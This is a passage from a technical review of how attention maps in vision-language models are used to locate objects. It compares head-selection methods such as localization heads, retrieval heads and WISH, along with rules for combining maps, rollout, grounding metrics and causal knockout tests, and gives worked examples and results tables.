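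Kang and colleagues argue that counting over many examples removes heads whose clusters are unrelated to the text. The count can't guarantee this, since a head that always attends to one bright sink also has an entropy of 0. Their comparison with human outlines of the objects is better evidence. Heads with a higher selection frequency overlapped more with the outlines, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

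To find an object in a new picture, they take the three highest-ranked heads, smooth each map slightly, add the maps together and keep the patches above the mean. They then draw a box around the largest region. The table shows how often this box matched the human-drawn box. A match required the two boxes to share at least half of the area they cover together.

| Method | Training for the task | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
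|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | none | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | none | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| GroundVLP | none | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Shikra-7B | fine-tuned | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Ferret-7B | fine-tuned | 87.5 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| UNINEXT | fine-tuned | 92.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| CogVLM-17B | fine-tuned | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

Shikra and Ferret are the fairest comparison because they use the same base language model as LLaVA-1.5. Three of its heads nearly matched them, but the best fine-tuned models of the time were 5 to 9 points ahead of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

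When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the box's coordinates instead, it was right on 2.9 percent of RefCOCOg examples. So a head's map can show a location clearly even when the model's answer gets it wrong.

Both criteria, attention sum and entropy, are necessary. On RefCOCO, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 87.2 with both, 23.9 with the attention sum alone and 31.3 with entropy alone. Choosing the best three heads separately for each picture gave only 67.4, so fixing them in advance is better. Averaged over ten models, scores for outlining the object rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. But an average over all heads sometimes beats single heads, as the next section describes.

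### Head attribution

None of this tests whether the model needs its localization heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that the obvious test, blocking one head at a time, reveals little. The models had to name the main object in a photograph in one word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80 percent of the photographs, no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of the change in the answer's logit (the score a word gets before the softmax).

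One reason is that heads can stand in for each other. Suppose heads A and B both carry "dog" to the answer, and either is enough. Blocking A alone changes nothing, and neither does blocking B alone. The paper's method, head attribution, therefore blocks many different groups of heads and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

Here $x$ contains a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each blocked one, and $\hat\pi$ is the predicted logit, on a scale where 0 is the logit with all heads blocked and 1 is the logit with none blocked. The coefficients $\theta$ are the heads' contributions. If the experiment blocks A and B independently half the time, each gets a coefficient of 0.5, because the logit is always 1 with A intact and averages 0.5 with A blocked.

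The method blocks a head by replacing the image tokens' keys and values with average ones, which disturbs the model less than setting them to zero. The linear model explained more than 77 percent of the variation in the logit in each of the ten models.

The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much attention a head gave to the image. In the LLaVA models, some early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Restoring most of the logit took far fewer heads than removing most of it, especially in larger models. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to produce an answer without being necessary for it.

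Head attribution is too slow for everyday use, since each photograph needs many runs of the model.

### Visual retrieval heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, ranked heads by attention in models asked to write the coordinates of a box around a described object. A head's score is the attention from the answer tokens to the image tokens inside the correct box, averaged over the answer tokens and over 200 examples. They call the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. To decide which scoring rule to trust, they masked the top heads under this rule and others, setting the heads' whole output to zero, and measured the loss of accuracy.

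Masking 20 selected attention heads, about 2 percent of the total, cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on RefCOCO from 86.2 to 7.5 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 91.3 to 20.4 percent. Masking 20 random heads lowered either model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. After the selected heads were masked, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually still produced a well-formed bounding box, but in the wrong place, so masking had not simply broken its ability to write.

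Masking the same heads also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on questions that don't ask for a box, from 78.2 to 36.9 percent on questions about objects in computer-generated scenes and from 88.4 to 74.5 percent on counting. Masking localization heads lowered performance on RefCOCO much less than masking retrieval heads did, so a compact attention map is a poor guide to which heads a model depends on.

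Finding retrieval heads also takes few examples. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five to ten examples with boxes recovered nearly the same 20 heads as 200 examples. Heads found in one model also carried over to others built on the same language model. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's score fell from 85.8 to 5.8 percent when Park and colleagues masked the same heads they had found in Magma-8B.

### WISH

A fixed list of heads can't show which ones mattered for a particular word. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) estimates each head's effect separately for every generated word, using gradients instead of repeated knockouts.

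They take the vector at the position that predicts the word, after the layer in question, and convert it into word scores with the model's final output matrix. This shortcut is known as the logit lens. The gradient $G_j$ is the rate at which the target word's score rises as the head gives more attention $A_j$ to token $j$. Blocking a set of image tokens $R$ removes their weights and rescales the others to add up to one. The estimated drop in the word's score is

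$$\Delta(R)\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j},\qquad \bar G=\sum_k A_kG_k$$

where $k$ runs over all tokens the head can attend to. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the bus, 0.1 to the sky and 0.7 to text, with gradients of 5, 0 and 1. Then $\bar G$ is 1.7, and blocking the bus should lower the score by 0.2 × 3.3 / 0.8, or about 0.83.

To rank heads, WISH applies the formula only to image tokens where $A_j(G_j-\bar G)$ is positive. In the example, only the bus meets this condition, so the head's score is 0.83. WISH then sorts the heads by score and cuts the list at the knee, the point where the steep drop in scores flattens out. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. Cutting at the knee did about as well as using the best fixed number of heads, 64, which the researchers had to find by tuning on training data.

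Wahba and colleagues then ran real knockouts on six models. They blocked the chosen heads' attention to the image at the position that predicts an object word. The word's log-probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 nats on PASCAL VOC and by 0.53 to 1.75 nats on COCO. A drop of 0.88 nats leaves a word with about 41 percent of its original probability. Blocking random sets of the same number of heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04 nats.

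WISH had a larger effect than five other ways of choosing the same number of heads. The best alternative, a weighting from an earlier method called DEX-AR, had about two thirds of WISH's effect. The other four had at most 37 percent of it, including two that used human outlines to find the heads with the best maps of the object. The test favors WISH, which selects heads by an estimate of nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Still, the result shows that the estimate works and that heads with accurate maps can have little influence on the word. The knockouts apply only at the predicting position, so they miss image content that reached the word through the question.

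On PASCAL VOC, the heat maps built from WISH's heads also overlapped the named object better than those of six other methods in all six models, by 1.1 to 10.3 points. However, more of their brightness fell outside the object than with some rival methods.

Maps for words like "a" often highlighted the object the model was about to name. Hiding the region highlighted for such a word lowered the next noun's probability more than hiding the regions highlighted for other such words in the caption. The maps for small words can therefore show some of the visual evidence behind an answer.

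### Twelve ways of scoring heads in one model

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined how much the choice of heads depends on the scoring method. They started from the retrieval-head paper and from *Gaze Heads* by Gandikota and Bau (2026). By their account, Gandikota and Bau asked a model what was happening in a given panel of a comic strip and ranked heads by how much the last prompt token attended to that panel. When they then forced the top heads to attend to a chosen panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1 percent of the time.

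Kadir and Sonntag made strips of six pictures and scored the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152, by their average attention to the picture in question. They varied three things:

- **Question type:** by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.")
- **Query position:** the last prompt token, the question's words or the generated answer
- **Images:** comics or COCO photographs

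This gives 12 scoring methods, each with its own list of the top 100 heads.

| What changes | Heads shared out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Question type | 55 | 35–79 |
| Query position | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random lists of 100 would share about nine heads, so even the lowest overlaps are well above chance. Much of the disagreement between lists comes from reading attention from the last prompt token. With that method, only 35 to 37 heads stayed on the list when the question type changed, compared with 73 to 79 when attention was read from the question's words.

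Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the model needs the heads on each list. In one test, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about what a photograph showed and blocked the listed heads' attention to the whole image. The score is the drop in the probability of the correct letter, minus the drop when the photograph is unrelated to the options. In the other test, they used a grid of four photographs, hid only the cell with the answer from the listed heads, and compared the result with that of hiding another cell. Graying out the answer's cell for the whole model gives the highest score possible in this test, 0.716.

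| Question type and query position | Whole image blocked (comics / COCO) | Answer's cell hidden (comics / COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Position, last prompt token | −0.009 / −0.002 | 0.004 / 0.001 |
| Position, question's words | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.194 / 0.222 |
| Position, generated answer | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.226 / 0.268 |
| Description, last prompt token | 0.002 / −0.002 | 0.005 / 0.007 |
| Description, question's words | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.381 / 0.333 |
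| Description, generated answer | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.247 / 0.181 |

The model hardly depended on the heads found from the last prompt token, including those found by the *Gaze Heads* method. It depended more on the heads found from the question's words, especially when the question described an object. But blocking the heads on the strongest list only lowered the correct letter's probability from about 0.99 to 0.88, so other heads could make up for most of the loss.

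Blocking that list only at the question, the options and the chat template gave a score of 0.140, while blocking it only at the last position gave 0. This fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that image content reaches the answer through the question. The head-attribution paper instead found that image content went to the final token and to the word "ASSISTANT" in the chat template, not to the question. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Kadir and Sonntag grouped the chat template with the question, and their prompts listed candidate answers for the model to compare with the image, while the head-attribution paper's prompt, "What is the main object in the image?", listed none.

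Heads that attend mostly to text, all the heads of three layers and even 400 random heads scored at most 0.025, so the effect wasn't general damage from blocking so many heads. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002, so a large attention sum alone doesn't show that the model depends on a head.

The result for descriptions and the question's words also held in Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029). In five models tested on other benchmarks, all lists from the question's words or the generated answer beat a random list. Lists from the last prompt token scored at most 0.024, except in Qwen3.5-9B, where they scored 0.223. That exception may be an artifact, because Qwen3.5-9B has only 128 heads in its ordinary attention layers, so any two lists of 100 heads must share at least 72.

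### Why one random set of heads misleads

Heads in some layers matter more than heads in others, so a random set drawn from the whole model is a weak control. Kadir and Sonntag matched their controls by layer. If a list has 12 heads in layer 20 and three in layer 21, each control has 12 other heads from layer 20 and three others from layer 21. They drew 20 such sets for most lists and 250 for the two strongest.

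With $R$ random sets, of which $b$ score at least as high as the chosen heads, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With one random set as a control, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. With 20 sets it is 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004. After a correction for testing 12 lists, only the two lists with 250 controls could reach significance. Both did, scoring 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Little can be concluded from the other ten lists' failure to reach significance.

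A single draw of heads is most misleading in steering experiments like the one in *Gaze Heads*. Before the softmax, Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the chosen heads' match scores for one cell of a grid and subtracted 10,000 for the rest of the image, so each head put practically all of its attention on that cell. They then measured how much more likely the correct letter was with the heads steered to the right cell than to a wrong one.

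None of the 12 lists of heads clearly beat its layer-matched random sets. The list with the highest necessity score, built from COCO descriptions and the question's words, scored 0.148 for steering, while its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could make the chosen heads look either special or useless.

Random heads may do so well because the steering is so strong. In a small pilot that added and subtracted only 3, the two lists of heads, one from descriptions and one from the question's words, scored 0.87 and 0.79. Their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20, and none scored as high as the chosen heads. Five random sets per list are too few to show whether weak steering identifies the right heads.

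Using only one random set is less of a problem in necessity tests, where random sets hardly vary (a standard deviation of 0.007 for the two lists with 250 controls). Park and colleagues compared their heads with a single random set, but in the four models they studied most closely, masking retrieval heads lowered RefCOCO scores by 58 to 85 points, while masking random heads lowered them by less than 2. Such a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, their random heads were not layer-matched, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B all 20 retrieval heads are in layers 14 to 19, so part of the drop could come from disabling so many heads in those layers.

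### Question words or answer tokens

Park and colleagues recommend reading attention from the generated answer, while Kadir and Sonntag got their strongest result by reading it from the question's words. The table shows RefCOCO accuracy after Park and colleagues masked heads found with each method. Lower accuracy means the model depended more on those heads.

| Model | No masking | 20 heads, answer | 20 heads, question | 50 heads, answer | 50 heads, question |
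|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 20.4 | 51.1 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 32.0 | 45.7 | 17.0 | 10.4 |

With 20 heads, the answer tokens worked better than the question's words in all four models, though barely in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 50 heads, the question's words worked better in two of the four, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which Kadir and Sonntag studied with lists of 100 heads.

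The tasks also differ. A model that writes coordinates can attend to the image again before each number. In Kadir and Sonntag's test, the model chose one letter from options in the prompt, and it could compare those options with the image before it began to answer. Heads that work during a longer answer are unlikely to affect a one-letter answer.

Park and colleagues zeroed each head's entire output, including information from text, while Kadir and Sonntag blocked only the head's attention to the image. A head that passes a location from the question to the answer would therefore count as necessary in the first test but not in the second.

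The papers therefore don't contradict each other. The question's words are the better starting point for a multiple-choice question or a short answer with candidates in the prompt, while the answer tokens are better for coordinates and probably for long descriptions.

### Selecting heads and reporting the result

The right procedure depends on the claim. If a map only has to show where an object is, Kang and colleagues' three heads may be enough, after a check against boxes on new pictures. A claim that the answer depended on certain heads needs more work:

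1. Start from labelled examples with boxes, like those for choosing layers, and set aside separate questions for the tests below.
2. Rank the heads by their attention to the tokens inside the box, read from the question's words or the answer as the task requires. Rank them again on each half of the data. If the two lists differ much, collect more examples.
3. Try several list sizes. In Kadir and Sonntag's whole-image test, 20 to 60 heads gave scores of 0.015 to 0.045, and 100 to 160 heads gave 0.09 to 0.20. In a model with few ordinary attention heads, choose a percentage instead of a fixed number.
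4. Block the heads' attention to the image and measure the drop in the correct answer's probability. Do the same with at least 100 layer-matched random sets. Kadir and Sonntag recommend also matching the random heads by how much attention they give to the image.
5. Check for general damage. Blocking the same heads' attention to the image should not affect a question that the model can answer from text alone.
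6. Run the test questions with a blank image. On one set of mathematics questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 85 percent with a gray image and 82.5 percent with the real one, so those questions could not show whether it needed any visual head.

WISH can replace the ranking in step 2 when the goal is to explain a single word, because it needs no boxes and determines the number of heads automatically. The knockouts and random sets are still necessary.

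Researchers should report the model, question type, query position, images, number of heads, blocking method and spread of the random sets. For Kadir and Sonntag's strongest list, the report could read: "We ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B on 400 strips of COCO photographs by attention from the words of a question describing an object. Blocking the top 100 heads' attention to the image gave a necessity score of 0.126. For 250 layer-matched random sets, the average was −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.007."

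## Combining the maps into one map and one number

After choosing layers and heads, a researcher usually still has several maps for each picture. For example, three heads and a four-token description give 12 maps. The researcher has to combine them to show a single heat map, then reduce the result to a number to report a single grounding score. Even with the same attention weights, the choice of combining rule can change whether the object or an attention sink gets the highest value.

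### Six patches and two heads

Suppose an image has six patches. The question is about patch 2, and patch 6 is a visual attention sink. Heads A and B each put 0.40 of their attention on the image and the rest on text. The generic prompt row shows the two heads' mean map when the prompt asks only for a general description.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 (target) | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | Patch 6 (sink) |
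|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.015 | 0.105 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.235 |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Generic prompt | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.235 |
| Mean ÷ generic | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean − generic | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

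In the mean map, the target receives 26 percent of the image attention (0.105 of 0.40) and the sink receives 59 percent. Removing the sink raises the target's share to 64 percent. In head A alone, the target's share is 50 percent with the sink and 71 percent without it.

All of these figures come from the same model and the same picture, so a figure of 71 percent in one paper does not necessarily mean better grounding than 26 percent in another. Relative attention, which is not a share, is 7 on the target and 1 everywhere else, including the sink.

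### Means and maximums

The plain mean averages every head in every layer:

$$\bar A_i=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_i^{\ell,h}$$

Here $A_i^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ puts on image token $i$. Averaging requires no labels or tuning, but it relies on the useless heads cancelling out. Sinks remain in the average because many heads share them.

The plain mean also weights the heads unequally. Suppose a third head puts only 0.02 of its attention on the image, all of it on the target. Averaging its map with head B's gives the target 7 percent of the image attention. If a researcher first rescales each head's map to sum to one, the target gets 51 percent. The drawback of rescaling is that a head with almost no attention on the image then counts as much as one with nearly all of its attention there.

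The mean over a chosen set of heads $\mathcal H$ has the same form:

$$A_i^{\mathcal H}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in\mathcal H}A_i^{\ell,h}$$

Combining the maps of heads selected on earlier examples assumes that those heads also work on the new one. Kang and colleagues blur the maps of three localization heads and then add them up, which gives the same picture as averaging them. On RefCOCO, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 85.5 without blurring and 87.2 with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation was one patch. At 1.8 patches, the score fell to 84.3. A little blurring probably helps because two heads can peak on neighboring patches of the same object, and blurring makes those peaks overlap when the maps are added.

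The maximum keeps the largest weight that any head puts on each patch:

$$A_i^{\max}=\max_{\ell,h}A_i^{\ell,h}$$

The maximum over heads shows whether any head still attends to a patch. A post on the Hugging Face forum, *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, recommends it as a check on claims that deep layers stop attending to the image. The mean can be low even if one specialized head still attends to the image, so a low mean and a low maximum together are better evidence than a low mean alone.

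The maximum over heads makes a fragile heat map, because a single head with a sink is enough to make the sink bright. In the example, the sink still has a higher value than the target, 0.35 to 0.20. The values add up to 0.63, although neither head put more than 0.40 of its attention on the image, so the total can't be read as a share of attention. The total also tends to grow with the number of heads, which makes models of different sizes hard to compare.

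### Choosing heads separately for each phrase

A fixed set of heads may suit "the dog" and fail on "three flowers." Park and Han (2026), in *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, therefore choose heads again for every noun phrase. They work with models that can both interpret and generate images, and use the maps to train the generating part. Their procedure has four steps:

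1. Subtract each map's mean from it and set negative values to zero.
2. Average these maps over all heads and layers, and treat the 5 percent of image tokens with the highest averages as sinks. Discard every map that has less than 70 percent of its weight outside the sinks. In the remaining maps, set the sinks to zero.
3. Score each map $k$ by its total weight $u_k$ and its entropy $H_k$, which is high when the weight is spread out. Both are measured against the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the phrase's surviving maps:

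$$s_k=\frac{u_k-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}-\frac{H_k-\mu_H}{\sigma_H}$$

4. Add up the eight maps $\bar A_k$ with the best scores, giving more weight to the better ones, and rescale the result to sum to one:

$$A_p=\sum_{k=1}^{8}w_k\bar A_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k'=1}^{8}\exp(s_{k'}/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.07, so a map that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about four times the weight, and one that scores 0.5 higher gets more than a thousand times the weight.

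When patch 6 is the sink, applying the procedure to the six patches discards head B, whose remaining weight is all on the sink. The procedure only just keeps head A, which has 71 percent of its remaining weight outside the sink. The final map gives the target 100 percent, while the mean map gave it 26 percent for the same model attention.

Park and Han tested the rule with BLIP-3o 4B on 1,000 captioned pictures. They compared the maps with outlines from Grounded-SAM, a separate segmentation model, so the reference contains errors. With sinks removed in every case, a global set of heads put 32.1 percent of the map's weight inside the outline. Choosing heads per phrase raised this to 37.1 percent, and soft weighting raised it to 41.1 percent. The map's center of mass fell inside the outline 60, 65 and 72 percent of the time, respectively.

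The exact weighting seems to matter less than combining several maps. With $\tau=1$, which makes the eight weights much more even, 43.3 percent of the weight fell inside the outline, compared with 37.3 percent for the top map alone.

These results appear to contradict those of Kang and colleagues, who did much better with fixed heads than with heads chosen for each picture. Sinks may explain the difference. Choosing heads by compactness for a single picture can select one that attends to a single bright sink, and Park and Han discard such maps before scoring. But they also combine eight maps instead of three and use a different model, so this explanation is a guess.

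Their treatment of sinks could erase the object the procedure is meant to find. In a 576-token image, 5 percent is about 29 tokens, and a small object that many heads attend to could be among them.

### Attention rollout

All the rules so far use only the direct links between the query token and the image. They miss image content that reaches the answer through a word in the question. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to include such routes by multiplying the attention tables of successive layers:

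$$\hat A^{\ell}=\tfrac12\left(\bar A^{\ell}+I\right),\qquad R=\hat A^{L}\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^{1}$$

$\bar A^{\ell}$ is the layer's full attention table, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the direct path that carries each token's vector past the attention layer, and halving the sum makes each row add up to one again. The map is the query token's row of $R$, restricted to the image columns.

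Suppose the word "bus" puts 0.4 of its attention on the image patch showing the bus, and in the next layer the last prompt token puts 0.3 of its attention on the word "bus." Rollout halves these weights to 0.2 and 0.15 and multiplies them, which gives the patch a score of 0.03 even if the last token never attends to it directly.

The method assumes that attention and the direct path contribute equally in every layer, that all heads matter equally, and that an attention weight measures how much content moves. The last assumption fails most clearly for sinks, because many of them have value vectors close to zero.

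In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every other token gives the first one 80 percent of its attention, each layer moves 40 percent of what is left to the first token. After ten layers, only 0.6 percent remains for all the other tokens together. Shares also move only toward earlier tokens, which within the image would favor the top rows. Stretching the color scale of the finished map hides how little attention the map contains.

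*GLIMPSE* (2025) also notes that rollout amplifies noise, especially in deeper networks. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout with the plain mean on Pascal VOC, using human outlines of all the objects in a picture. For LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, a similar model, the prompt was "Classify the image," and the maps covered the whole answer. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the outlined objects, divided by the total area that either covers.

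| Model | Overlap, mean | Overlap, rollout | Weight inside outlines, mean | Weight inside outlines, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.1% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| BakLLaVA | 19.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% | 14.7% |
| Florence-2 | 21.2% | 26.6% | 20.5% | 21.3% |

In the earlier study of sinks in LLaVA-1.5, about 17 percent of the image tokens in Pascal VOC lay on objects, so a uniform map, with the same value everywhere, would put roughly 17 percent of its weight inside the outlines. The plain mean in LLaVA-1.5 is no better than this uniform map, and rollout is worse. Both look slightly better when measured by overlap because Bousselham and colleagues cut each map at whichever of 20 thresholds best fitted the human outline.

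Rollout did help with overlap in Florence-2, which has a separate encoder and decoder joined by cross-attention. It may also be more useful inside a vision encoder, where patches can attend in both directions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to the last layers of Gemma 3's vision encoder to link each of the 256 image tokens to regions of the picture. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), a study of models that read charts, tried multiplying gradient-weighted maps across layers but found that adding them revealed more.

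### Turning a map into a number

The simplest grounding score is the share of attention that goes to the image. *IKOD* (2025) averages this share over all layers and heads for each generated token in eight models to track how it changes over a long description. Because added text shrinks the share, it can fall even if the model relies on the image as much as before.

The score also depends on which layers are averaged. *CAR* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image's share of attention peaked in layers 13 to 19, both when the model located objects and when it read text. These layers are nearly the same as those containing the model's visual retrieval heads, but they exclude two of the three layers where attention fell most accurately on the evidence.

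In the six-patch example, the share of attention on the image is 0.40 for head A, head B and their mean, although only head A puts much attention on the target. This score can support only claims about routing.

The share inside a region $R$ is more specific:

$$E(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}A_i}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}A_i}$$

Bousselham and colleagues use the share of attention inside a human-drawn outline as a measure, which they call the energy pointing game. It can test a claim about location if the outline comes from someone who knows where the object is. A large region gets a high share even when attention is spread evenly, so the share should be compared with the region's area. In the example, the target covers a sixth of the picture and gets 26 percent of the image attention, 1.6 times what an even spread would give it.

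Rescaling changes this score too. Bousselham and colleagues, like many others, shift each map so that its lowest value is zero. For the mean map in the example, this raises the target's share from 26 to 29 percent. If the sink is removed first, the shift raises the target's share from 64 to 100 percent, because the other patches all have the same low value, which becomes zero.

Even a carefully computed region score can be affected by something other than grounding. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* replaced objects in photographs with others that fit the scene to varying degrees, such as a large piece of ham in place of an office laptop. The model's attention to the object was lower when the fit was moderate than when it was very good or very bad. Two pictures can therefore get different scores because the object fits the scene better in one than in the other.

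Entropy measures how widely the attention is spread. With $p_i$ as token $i$'s share of the image attention,

$$H=-\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the attention and highest when all tokens have equal shares. Low entropy is often taken as a sign of focus, but in the example head A has an entropy of 1.31 (with natural logarithms) and head B, which attends mainly to the sink, has 0.58. Choosing the head with the lower entropy would therefore select the wrong one. Removing the sink from the mean map more than doubles the target's share and leaves the entropy at 1.16.

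Unlike Kang and colleagues' spatial entropy, this entropy ignores position, so 25 equally bright patches get the same value whether they form one block or are scattered. Papers use similar names for both formulas, so values from different papers can't be compared without checking which formula each paper used.

Another option is to count the clusters. If the six patches lie in one row and the threshold is the mean, head A has two clusters and head B has one, so the count also favors the sink. If they lie in two rows of three, patches 2 and 6 touch at a corner, so head A has one cluster if patches that touch only at a corner count as connected, and two if they don't.

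| Number | Mean map | Mean map without the sink | Claim it can bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the image | 0.40 | 0.165 | Routing |
| Share of image attention on the target | 26% | 64% | Routing, and location if a human marked the target |
| Entropy | 1.16 | 1.16 | Routing, and only how spread out it is |
| Clusters, with the patches in one row | 2 | 1 | Routing, and only how scattered it is |

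None of these numbers can establish dependence, because computing them changes neither the image nor the model. They can't establish correctness either, although researchers test whether entropy or cluster counts predict it.

### When averaging everything works

Kang and colleagues found LLaVA-1.5's average map uninformative. Cao, Gui and Wang (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*. Their attend-and-segment method averages the maps from all heads and layers, and it did much better than single heads.

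The method lets a model describe a picture and then looks for each object that the description mentions. For every output token $t$, it subtracts the average map over all $r$ output tokens:

$$A_t^{\text{norm}}=\bar A_t-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\bar A_j$$

Subtracting the average map over all the answer's tokens from each token's map removes sinks that stay bright throughout the description. This is similar to dividing by a generic prompt's map, but it doesn't require a second run of the model or inflate tiny weights. It needs an answer of some length, because the average for a single-token answer is that token's own map, and subtracting it leaves zero everywhere. If a description keeps returning to one object, the subtraction would also remove some of the attention on that object.

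Cao and colleagues then average the maps of the tokens in a phrase's main noun and find the brightest point. They pass that point to SAM, a segmentation model, which outlines the object there.

The researchers measured mask recall, which reflects how many of the reference objects a method outlines and describes correctly. Averaging all the attention maps gave 46.6 percent with DIFFLMM, their variant of LLaVA-1.5 with an additional vision encoder, and 44.2 percent with the original LLaVA-1.5. GLaMM, a model trained to produce such outlines, reached 41.8 percent. Single heads of DIFFLMM averaged 18.4 percent, and the best reached 34.3 percent.

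The choice of heads accounts for much of the disagreement with Kang and colleagues. Cao and colleagues tried 16 heads, taken at regular intervals from four layers. A random choice of 16 from the model's roughly one thousand heads would miss all of the ten best about 85 percent of the time. Their result shows that the average beats an arbitrary head, but three well-chosen heads could still beat the average. One of their pictures shows the attention of head 14 in layer 15 clearly on a cat. Kang and colleagues' second-ranked head in LLaVA-1.5-7B is head 13 of layer 14, so the two could be the same head if one paper counts from zero and the other from one.

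Normalization explains less. Without the subtraction, the average still scored 44.1 percent, far above any of the single heads.

The tasks also need different things from a map. Attend-and-segment needs only one point on the object, from which SAM produces the shape. When Cao and colleagues gave SAM the whole map instead of the point, recall fell from 46.6 to 36.5 percent. Kang and colleagues draw a box around the map's bright region, so they need the map to show the object's full extent, and they often have to separate the object from similar ones nearby. An average map can have its peak in the right place while most of its weight lies elsewhere.

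Even the brightest point on the map is often in the wrong place. In a test on COCO photographs, it fell on an object of the right category 34 percent of the time with LLaVA-1.5 and 40 percent with DIFFLMM, compared with 11 percent for a random point.

The studies also differ in query position. Cao and colleagues read attention as the model generates the object's name, while Kang and colleagues read it from the last token of a description in the prompt. In the Pascal VOC test, where the average was no better than a blank map, Bousselham and colleagues combined the attention from all the answer tokens.

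The best head can differ between tasks, even within one model. *CAR* tested each of the 16 heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder as a way to choose which image tokens to keep. Head 13 was best for locating objects and head 2 for answering questions. Averaging the heads avoids relying on one that suits only one task, but the average includes many that suit neither.

A direct test would replace the average in attend-and-segment with Kang and colleagues' three heads. Until someone runs it, the average is a reasonable default for finding a single point in LLaVA-like models when the answer has several words. It is a poor choice for outlines, and probably for larger models too, since the all-layer average in Qwen2.5-VL-32B did little better than guessing.

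*Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, July 2026) also combines the attention on image tokens across all heads and layers. It does this for each answer token and places the result on the vision encoder's patch grid. The method is designed for models that answer questions about charts, and it is fast because it needs no gradients. The paper reports that a deletion metric validates the maps' causal faithfulness to the model's behavior.

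That result is evidence about dependence, which none of the four numbers above measures. It doesn't show that averaging everything is better than choosing heads, since an average can pass the deletion test if it includes enough good heads. Charts also make the test easier to pass. Much of a chart is blank, so hiding a region that is bright on the map will usually remove more bars and labels than hiding a random region of the same size. A stricter comparison would hide other bars and labels instead of a random region.

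## Testing whether the answer depended on the highlighted region

Researchers test attention maps in three ways. Comparing a map with boxes that people drew tests only whether the map highlights the same location. Changing the image tests whether the answer depended on a region. Blocking attention inside the model tests whether the answer depended on the links that the map displays, although the model may have other routes to the same information. Each test needs a control, because even a useless map scores above zero.

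### Overlap with human boxes

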